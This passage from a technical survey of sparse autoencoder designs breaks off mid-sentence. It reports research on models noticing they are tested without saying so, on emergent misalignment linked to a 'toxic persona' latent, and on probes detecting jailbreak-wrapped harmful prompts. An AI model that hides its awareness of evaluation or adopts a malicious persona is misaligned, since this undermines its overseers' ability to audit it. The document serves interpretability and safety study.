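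Anthropic also develops alternatives to SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an autoencoder with no sparse layer. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, which replaces the list of latents, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. The researchers train both copies to make the result match the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers do not directly train the descriptions to be faithful or readable, so they checked their findings with other methods. The only new post in Anthropic's October 2026 update is about another technique, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model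 represents at its intermediate layers.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Its main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which is why it built SAEs. It now puts more weight on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what a model is thinking. One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems than before.

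## OpenAI: a fixed number of active latents

In June 2024 OpenAI published an SAE design without a sparsity penalty. Its activation rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. OpenAI's team therefore chose the number of active latents in advance, instead of choosing a penalty and then measuring how many latents stayed active, as Anthropic's team did.

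Gao and colleagues defend TopK on practical grounds, without a theory of what features are like. They acknowledge that using the same number of latents for every token is probably not ideal.

### The rule and the case for it

The decoder is the same as in the 2023 designs. The encoder and the main loss become

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

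If $k = 2$ and the pre-activations are 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.3, the latents become 5, 3, 0 and 0. The loss has no penalty that pulls the two nonzero latents towards zero. In the earlier one-latent example, an L1 penalty shrank a true value of 5 to 4. Without that penalty, the loss is $(5 - f)^2$, which is lowest at $f = 5$.

To test whether the L1 penalty had shrunk activations, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, froze the decoder and the choice of active latents on each token, and adjusted only the activation sizes to get the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the sizes rose on average, as they should if the penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs they changed less and showed no upward bias. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in error between the two designs, so TopK SAEs must also have had better directions or a better choice of latents.

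Direct control of L0 also saves work. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, the team tried five L1 coefficients and had to interpolate between the results to estimate the error at an L0 of 128. A TopK SAE with $k = 128$ has that L0 from the first training step at any dictionary width, so the team could vary the width alone.

SAEs of different widths are still not fully comparable at the same $k$. Choosing 32 latents out of 32,768 conveys about 362 bits of information, while choosing 32 out of 16.8 million conveys about 650. Some of the wider SAE's lower error comes from this extra information, which is why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing errors across widths.

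The team kept every decoder direction at length one, as Bricken and colleagues had. TopK leaves no scaling loophole for this constraint to close, but the team found that it still reduced the error slightly. They also tested the encoder bias, which the formula above omits. It made no difference to the final error, although training converged a little more slowly without it.

### A rule from 2013

Gabriel Goh, one of the paper's contributors, suggested using TopK, which Makhzani and Frey (2013) had introduced in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* for small images of handwritten digits and toys. Other methods of the time combined penalties, sampling steps and special activation functions, and some still didn't guarantee a sparse code for every input. Makhzani and Frey wanted to see how well sparsity alone would work, so selecting the $k$ largest units was the only nonlinear step in their network. They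 used the same weight matrix for the encoder and decoder.

They also proved a condition under which the $k$ largest units are the right ones. Suppose an input is an exact sum of $k$ dictionary directions of length one, with strengths from $z_1$ (the strongest) down to $z_k$ (the weakest), and that no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity above $\mu$ in size. Overlap with the other directions can lower the score of a direction that is present by at most $k\mu z_1$. It can raise the score of an absent one to at most $k\mu z_1$. Every direction that is present therefore scores at least as high as every absent one if

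$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

SAEs for language models cannot meet this condition. With $k = 32$ and equal strengths, $\mu$ must be at most 1/64, about 0.016. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per activation, and among 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have a similarity of about 0.036 or more. The theorem covers the worst case, so TopK may still choose well most of the time, but only experiments can show whether it does.

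### Keeping latents alive

TopK can easily produce dead latents. A latent outside the top $k$ gets no training signal from the reconstruction error on that token, so one that is never in the top $k$ does not improve. Makhzani and Frey observed this in 2013. With a small $k$, a few units became tied to groups of training images in the first rounds of training, and the others stopped changing. To prevent this, they started at $k = 100$ and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

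Gao and colleagues kept $k$ constant and used two other measures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. A latent in the top $k$ early in training therefore adds something that resembles the input, which probably helps it stay in use. This initialization also substantially reduced the reconstruction error. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used the same initialization, and OpenAI's team describes that work as concurrent with its own.

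The other measure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK. The team counts a latent as dead when it has not activated for 10 million tokens. On each token, training then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and what it misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Among the dead latents, take those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
3. Use only these latents to build an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the missing part.
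4. Add the estimate's error to the loss with a small weight $\alpha$, typically 1/32:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

The estimate, which is not part of the reconstruction, trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to capture, until some become useful enough to reach the top $k$. Anthropic's resampling also aimed to revive dead latents, but it reset them abruptly at a few chosen steps, while AuxK works continuously. AuxK adds about 10% to training compute. At large scale it very occasionally produced an invalid number, which the team replaced with zero to keep the run from collapsing.

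With both measures, only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's largest SAE were dead. That left about 15 million of its 16 million latents alive, compared with 11.7 million of the 34 million in Anthropic's dictionary. The comparison is rough because the two SAEs were trained on different language models. OpenAI's ReLU baselines had as few dead latents as its TopK SAEs, or fewer, so the L1 penalty did not cause Anthropic's dead latents, or at least not by itself. OpenAI had used resampling for the GPT-2 baselines and gradually increased the penalty for the GPT-4 ones.

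AuxK could in principle make useless latents activate just often enough not to count as dead. Gao and colleagues did not see the separate cluster of very rare latents that Bricken and colleagues had found, but the 10-million-token cut-off Gao and colleagues used makes it hard for latents that rare to persist.

### Making wide dictionaries affordable

Most of the arithmetic in an SAE involves zeros. With 2.1 million latents on GPT-2 small, multiplying all the latents by the decoder takes about 1.6 billion multiplications per token. If only 32 latents are active, using just their 32 decoder columns takes about 25,000. Standard software does the full calculation, so OpenAI's team wrote kernels (low-level programs for graphics processors) that skip the zeros.

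A training step involves six matrix multiplications of about the same size: one for the encoder, one for the decoder and four for the gradients. The kernels reduce the work in the decoder's multiplication and three of the gradient calculations. The team nearly eliminated the fourth gradient calculation by summing over the batch before multiplying. Only the encoder's multiplication stays at full size, because TopK selects the largest pre-activations, which requires computing all of them. In theory, a training step could therefore need as little as a sixth of the computation.

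For the largest SAE, the team also split the dictionary into 512 parts of about 33,000 latents each. The processors had to exchange candidates at every step so that the top $k$ came from the whole dictionary. To reduce this overhead, the team used batches of 131,072 tokens, when 2,048 or 4,096 was usual. A naive implementation could be ten times slower at this scale.

The kernels require sparse latents, which methods other than TopK also produce. TopK's advantage is that the number of active latents is small and known from the start. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe begins training with about 10,000 active latents per token, so such kernels would save less in the early steps.

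### What the scaling laws predict

Gao and colleagues fitted scaling laws to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations. These laws predict the normalised reconstruction error, and one of them includes $k$, the number of active latents, as a variable. Anthropic's earlier scaling laws predicted the training loss, which combined reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, at a single L1 coefficient.

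The simplest law gives the lowest error for an amount of compute $C$, measured as a fraction of the compute that went into training GPT-4:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

The predicted error is 0.31 at a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.24 at a hundred times that. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the error above 0.09 by about 18%, so halving that part takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

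A second law gives the error after training to convergence for $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$, so it acts as a floor. The formula gives these errors:

| $k$ | 32,768 latents | 131,072 latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
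| 32 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

According to the formula, quadrupling $k$ in an SAE with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ reduces the error more than quadrupling the number of latents. Matching the error at $k = 128$ while keeping $k$ at 32 would take about 290,000 latents, nearly nine times the original number. The formula doesn't measure whether the extra active latents are interpretable, and it fails when $k$ approaches the number of entries in an activation, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

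The team also found that the highest learning rate that still works falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, so an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs a quarter of the learning rate and about six times as many tokens. The token trend cannot continue forever, because each latent would receive less and less training signal. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error at the same $k$, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

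The floors surprised the team, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. The team suggested that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can only memorise. In a test on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. The noise explanation is plausible, but the fitted floors are not reliable estimates of a real limit, since the second law has a floor of 0.16 even at $k = 512$, well above the 0.09 in the first.

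### The GPT-4 dictionary and four measures of quality

With these methods, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. The team did not have enough compute to train it to convergence.

Gao and colleagues proposed four measures of quality besides low error at a given L0, which they did not regard as the goal. The first is the effect on the language model's predictions. With this SAE, as described above, the predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

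Another measure tests whether the SAE contains features that people would expect. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a language or a person's occupation. For each task, they looked for the single latent whose pre-activation best predicted the answer. In the largest SAE, such latents began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens of training. The test takes little compute, but it assumes the chosen categories are natural for a language model, and the team found its scores quite noisy.

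To measure explainability, the team used Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a latent by the token patterns that activate it. It finds the shortest stretch of text that still triggers the latent and checks which tokens can be replaced with wildcards. A good explanation has to predict most of the latent's activations (high recall) without predicting many false ones (high precision). Earlier scoring methods gave too much weight to recall. If a latent responds to "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" covers every case but also predicts many activations that don't happen. The new measure avoids this by also scoring precision, but token patterns can only describe simple latents. When the team replaced every latent in a GPT-2 SAE with its simulated version, GPT-2 in the best case predicted text better than a model that looks only at the previous token, but most of what the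 SAE had captured remained unexplained.

The fourth measure is how widely removing a single latent changes the model's predictions for the current token and later ones. If removal changes a tenth of the possible outputs equally and leaves the rest unchanged, the score is 10%. Latents scored 10–14%, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored 60%. This measure resembles the idea behind Anthropic's April 2024 proposal that features should have sparse effects, but OpenAI used it to evaluate SAEs rather than train them.

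Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. Raising $k$ improved the classification scores up to a point and made the latents' effects on the output sparser, but it also made latents harder to describe with token patterns. At $k = 512$ in GPT-2 small, the classification scores and the sparsity of effects both got worse, because the SAE had learned many latents that were active most of the time. These measures therefore don't determine a correct $k$, just as the L1 designs had no natural value for $\lambda$.

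### What a fixed $k$ gets wrong

If OpenAI had chosen TopK because it believed that every token contains the same number of features, the paper would be evidence of a real disagreement with the other labs. Gao and colleagues suggest the opposite. They found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct and proposed that these tokens contain more features. They also wrote that it would be better to fix the average number of active latents than the number on each token. (BatchTopK, a later variant, does roughly this.)

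The fixed limit seems to have distorted some latents. The two most frequently active latents in the GPT-2 SAEs, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, track position in the text. One grows stronger towards the end and the other towards the beginning. The team suspected that both would have been active more often, with lower values, if TopK had not cut them off.

A TopK SAE can also overfit to the value of $k$ used in training. In the first version of the paper, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with one $k$ and then ran them with another. The error kept falling when $k$ was slightly above its training value. Makhzani and Frey had similarly found that using somewhat more than $k$ units after training slightly improved classification. At higher values of $k$, the error became substantially worse, probably because latents ranked well below the cut-off for a token never contributed to its reconstruction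 during training, so training hadn't corrected the amounts they would add.

The remedy is to train on two limits at once, an approach the team called Multi-TopK. With the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

the error no longer rose when more latents were active, although it was slightly higher at $k$ itself. The resulting SAE also worked just as well with a fixed threshold in place of TopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The 2025 conference version of the paper leaves out these experiments.

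Other weaknesses had little to do with TopK. The team trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. When the team looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, they found that many of the latents they examined, especially in GPT-4, still responded to unrelated things.

### The GPT-4o dictionary and the "toxic persona"

A year later OpenAI used the same design to investigate a safety problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, trained an SAE on GPT-4o with $k = 64$. They kept the default AuxK settings, with 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32, and the cut-off of 10 million tokens. Other settings changed considerably:

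| | GPT-4 SAE (2024) | GPT-4o SAE (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16 million | 2.1 million |
| Training tokens | 40 billion | 136 billion |
| Tokens per latent | 2,500 | 65,000 |
| Passage length | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Position in the model | Five-sixths of the way through | Middle layer |

The longer passages address one weakness acknowledged in the 2024 paper, but the team kept plain TopK, which has another. Wang and colleagues do not compare TopK with other activation rules. Tom Dupré la Tour worked on both papers, and Wang and colleagues thank Leo Gao in the later one for advice and infrastructure, so working code and experience may explain the choice as well as any advantage of TopK does.

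The safety problem was emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance, it can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues searched for the cause in four steps:

1. Run GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and calculate how much each latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning.
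2. Take the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. Steer the model with each one, which means adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations, and grade the answers. Keep the latents that most increase misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones, while at most 10% of answers become incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining latents most strongly.

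Ten latents passed. The most powerful ranked tenth by increase and responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering GPT-4o towards it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 57%, and steering fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the fine-tuned model does too.

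The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the ordinary test detected no misalignment. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could grade it automatically. But when they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the latent still ranked 58th out of 2.1 million.

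This is good evidence that a TopK dictionary can be useful in practice, and the team reports making faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods. It doesn't show that TopK was necessary, since the team didn't try the same search with another kind of SAE.

### From activation differences to attribution

The 2025 search could miss important latents, because the ones that change most after fine-tuning may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. It also required two closely related models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing addressed both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) by estimating each latent's effect on a single model's answers.

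The direct way to measure this effect would be to reset one decoder direction to its average value and see how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Doing so for 2 million latents would take far too many runs. The gradient gives an approximation for all of them at once. If $a_t$ is the activation on token $t$, $\bar{a}$ the average activation, and $g_t$ the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to $a_t$, the estimated effect is

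$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Suppose moving the activation one unit along a latent's direction lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units above its average in that direction. The score is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation in that direction were reset to its average. If a direction has no influence on the answer, its score is zero even when the activation is 10 units above average. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes quickly.

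Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this score over the prompt, then subtracted the score for a good answer from the score for a bad answer to the same prompt. They used 35 pairs of answers for a model fine-tuned on wrong health information, and 148 pairs for a model that sometimes agreed with users when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 latents with the highest scores included more latents that could change the behaviour than the 100 with the largest activation differences. The same latent, which responded to outraged political writing, ranked first in both cases. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted agreement by 40%.

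Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already multiplied activation by gradient in 2024 to find a profanity latent in GPT-2, and Anthropic had proposed a training penalty based on the same product. The 2025 version uses only the decoder directions, not the encoder or the activation function, so researchers could apply it unchanged to an SAE from Anthropic or DeepMind. TopK therefore matters for this method only if it leads to better directions.

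In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the GPT-4o SAE to examine the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The latent with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

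OpenAI does not appear to have published new SAE work in 2026. It had already begun to explore a different approach in 2025. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training the language model itself to be easier to trace, so that researchers have less need to take its activations apart afterwards.

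## Google DeepMind: separating whether a latent is on from how strongly

Google DeepMind published two SAE designs in 2024, Gated in April and JumpReLU in July, and used JumpReLU to train large public collections of SAEs. Both start from the observation that a latent's activation determined two things in the 2023 designs. The latent contributed to the reconstruction only if its activation was nonzero, and the size of the activation set how much of the latent's decoder direction the SAE added.

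Deciding whether a latent is on requires the L1 penalty, because nothing else in the loss makes the SAE sparse. When the SAE estimates how strongly the latent is on, the penalty only makes the estimate too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call these two jobs detection and estimation and propose penalising only detection. They doubted that correcting the sizes after training, as Wright and Sharkey had done, would be enough. An SAE trained with the penalty may also have learned worse directions, which rescaling each latent cannot fix.

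### The Gated SAE

A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent, one for the gate and one for the magnitude:

$$\pi^{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$\pi^{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}$$

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{mag}}_i) & \text{if } \pi^{\text{gate}}_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

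Two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE 50% larger. The team avoided this by making row $i$ of $W_{\text{mag}}$ equal to row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a learned factor $e^{r_i}$. Both paths then measure the activation along the same direction, and each latent needs only two extra numbers, the scale $r_i$ and a second bias.

Training the gate is harder. A small change in a gate's pre-activation usually leaves the gate open or closed as before, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. The team therefore added a second reconstruction, which uses only the gate's pre-activations:

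$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}(f)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}}_i) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

The first term trains the SAE's real output. The other two amount to the 2023 loss, applied to the gate alone. The gate learns to detect features as an L1 encoder does. Its values shrink too, but this does little damage because the SAE uses only their sign.

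In the one-latent example from the first section, with a true value of 5 and $\lambda = 2$, the gate's pre-activation settles at 4, which is positive, so the latent is on. No penalty acts on the magnitude, so it can be 5. If $r_i = 0$ and the magnitude's bias is larger than the gate's by 1, the magnitude path gives 1 more than the gate path, which cancels the shrinkage for every strength at which the latent is on. A feature of strength 1 gives a gate pre-activation of 0 and stays off.

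In the third term, "frozen" means that the gate's reconstruction uses the decoder without changing it. Otherwise the decoder would learn partly from the gate's estimates, which are too small. The extra pass through the decoder adds 50% to the compute for each training step. It adds less to the total training time, much of which is spent producing the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

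To check for shrinkage, the team calculated

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

An SAE that always returns 4 for a true 5 has $\gamma = 16/20 = 0.8$. An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$ even if its reconstructions are imperfect. The Gated SAEs for a one-layer model had $\gamma$ of about 1, while those with ReLU and L1 had $\gamma$ below 1, and it fell further as $\lambda$ rose. The team found the same in Pythia-2.8B, an open model. At many of the places they tested, Gated SAEs also needed half as many active latents as the ReLU SAEs for the same loss recovered.

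### How much of the gain came from fixing shrinkage

Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of that improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. The resulting SAE had the same architecture as a Gated SAE and no shrinkage, but it closed little of the gap, so most of the benefit must have come from better directions. OpenAI's team found something similar when they readjusted the activation sizes in ReLU SAEs. The L1 penalty evidently damages what the SAE learns more than the simple one-latent calculation suggests.

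The team also tested the design on the one-layer model with parts removed or changed. Letting the second reconstruction train the decoder made the results clearly worse. Removing the scale $r_i$ made them slightly worse, as did giving the two paths entirely separate weights, even though that SAE could express more functions. The team concludes that every key part was necessary for strong performance, which seems too strong for the parts that made only a small difference.

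Even the frozen decoder was unnecessary with a different penalty. In *Jumping Ahead*, the July paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated SAEs with Anthropic's April 2024 penalty, which multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector, and let the second reconstruction update the decoder. These SAEs were about as accurate at a given L0 as the originals, and they no longer needed resampling. The original Gated SAEs had about 40% dead latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B even with resampling.

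Gates might make the encoder too powerful. Language models contain no such step functions, so a gated encoder could extract information that the model itself cannot use. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a simple encoder to avoid this risk. DeepMind's team saw no sign of the problem on held-out data or when people examined the latents, but acknowledged that neither check shows whether a latent plays a causal role in the model's computation.

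### The JumpReLU SAE

The JumpReLU SAE returns to a single encoder and gives each latent a positive threshold $\theta_i$. Its activation function is the one Anthropic later adopted, which passes the pre-activation $\pi_i$ unchanged above the threshold and otherwise gives zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

Here $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active latents on the token. Anthropic's tanh penalty only approximates this count. With weight sharing, a Gated encoder can compute the same functions as a JumpReLU encoder, so the main change was in training:

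| | Gated (April 2024) | JumpReLU (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity term | L1 on the gate's pre-activations | Number of active latents |
| What trains the on-off decision | A second reconstruction | A substitute gradient near the threshold |
| Passes through the decoder per step | Two | One |
| Measure against dead latents | Resampling | None |

A JumpReLU SAE separates the two jobs more completely than a Gated SAE does. In a Gated SAE, the two paths share their detector directions, so the L1 penalty still influences the directions the magnitude path uses. In a JumpReLU SAE, the sparsity term trains only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder weights learn from reconstruction error alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this resembles TopK, where the activation rule enforces sparsity and the weights are trained only for reconstruction.

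### How a threshold can learn from a flat loss

On any one token, changing the threshold doesn't affect the loss unless the threshold crosses the pre-activation, at which point the loss jumps. The ordinary gradient with respect to the threshold is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

The average loss over all tokens behaves differently. Among billions of tokens, some have a pre-activation between 1.00 and 1.01, and raising the threshold from 1.00 to 1.01 switches the latent off on those. Each switch saves $\lambda$ and changes the squared error by some amount $I_i$, usually an increase. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, with the gradient

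$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

The factor $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many tokens a small change in the threshold affects. The change in error is $I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ includes the borderline latent at half its activation.

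In the one-latent example, switching off a latent at its threshold adds $\theta^2$ to the error. With $\lambda = 2$, training raises the threshold when $\theta^2$ is below 2 and lowers it when $\theta^2$ is above 2, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

A training step sees only a few thousand tokens, and hardly any of them lie exactly at the threshold. The team therefore uses all tokens in a narrow window around it. The width of the window, $\varepsilon$, is the bandwidth. The kernel $K$ determines how much weight each token gets, and the team's choice gives every token inside the window equal weight and every other token none. For a batch of $N$ tokens, the estimated gradient is

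$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is 1, the window is 0.1 wide, and 20 of 1,000 tokens fall inside it. The estimated density is 20/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.2. If switching the latent off on those tokens would add 1 to the error on average and $\lambda$ is 2, the gradient is (1 − 2) × 0.2 = −0.2, and the next step raises the threshold.

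Training software can calculate this without any special procedure for the batch. The team replaces two derivatives that don't exist in the ordinary sense, those of the activation function and of the step function $H$ that counts a latent as on or off:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i} \;\to\; -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$$\frac{\partial H(\pi_i - \theta_i)}{\partial \theta_i} \;\to\; -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

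Averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives the estimate above. These replacements are the straight-through estimator. Researchers had long used such estimators to train models containing step functions, and the paper justifies this one as an estimate of the true gradient of the average loss.

The bandwidth still needs tuning. If the window is too narrow, few tokens fall inside and the estimate is noisy, but a window that is too wide includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. The team settled on $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1, and also started every threshold at 0.001. Other common kernels gave similar results.

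The SAE protects its thresholds during training by learning the logarithm of each one, as in Anthropic's recipe, and by setting negative pre-activations to zero before applying JumpReLU. Setting them to zero doesn't change the output, but it keeps negative values out of the gradient estimate when a threshold is smaller than half the bandwidth.

The team kept every decoder direction at length one, although a penalty that counts active latents can't be lowered by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions to compensate. They later found that dropping the constraint made no difference to the trade-off between accuracy and L0, but had not fully explored the consequences. Both of the public collections described below keep the constraint. OpenAI's team found that fixed lengths slightly reduced the error, but DeepMind's measured no such benefit and seems to have kept the constraint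 because earlier designs used it.

### Gemma Scope, an open collection

In August 2024, DeepMind released JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that training SAEs cost too much for most researchers outside industry. Earlier SAEs for modern models usually covered one layer, and several of the largest were trained on models that outsiders could not examine. The team wanted to let others trace computations through a whole model, which requires SAEs at every layer.

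| Language model | Layers covered | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | 16,384 and 65,536, with other sizes up to 1 million at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | 16,384 and 131,072, with other sizes up to 1 million at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | 131,072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 3 of 42 | 16,384 and 131,072 |

In the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs on the attention output, the output of the neurons, and the residual stream of every layer. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 if versions with different L0s count separately. Together, these 400 or so SAEs contain more than 30 million latents, about as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic and OpenAI had each focused mainly on one place in one large model, so DeepMind's collection differs from theirs more in coverage than in total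 size.

The team trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The project used more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Storing the activations for 10 to 100 days cost at most about a tenth as much as producing them again, and it let the team train SAEs with many different penalties on the same data.

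Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had done slightly better than the alternatives and because, unlike TopK, it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The second reason comes close to a view about features, but OpenAI's team had also thought a fixed number of active latents was probably wrong. Both teams found evidence for this in the residual stream, where the reconstruction error in Gemma 2 9B, as in OpenAI's models, was lowest for the first tokens of a passage and rose as the text went on.

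### A test against a simpler method

In 2024, the project's first progress update named scaling SAEs and studying their basic properties as the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. By March 2025 the team had lowered the priority of that research, for reasons Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE against them. The team therefore tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task that other methods could also do.

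The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. It can use every direction in the activation, including ones that correlate with the labels only by chance. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE latents to rely on the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

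They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and set up the test as follows:

| | Training | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), an over-refusal benchmark and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | Four, including role-play and a string of adversarial text | Two others |
| Changes that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words, or ignore it as one item in a list | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |
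| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

A jailbreak is text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The added text made the task harder because some harmful prompts looked innocent and some harmless ones contained alarming words.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used somewhere between 5 and 20 latents (the update gives both figures) did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

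One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope SAEs had learned from ordinary text. Even the SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted like a conversation. The team therefore trained the SAEs further on real chat responses, but this closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' complete reconstructions. These probes could use all the latents, so any drop in performance must come from information that the SAE had lost:

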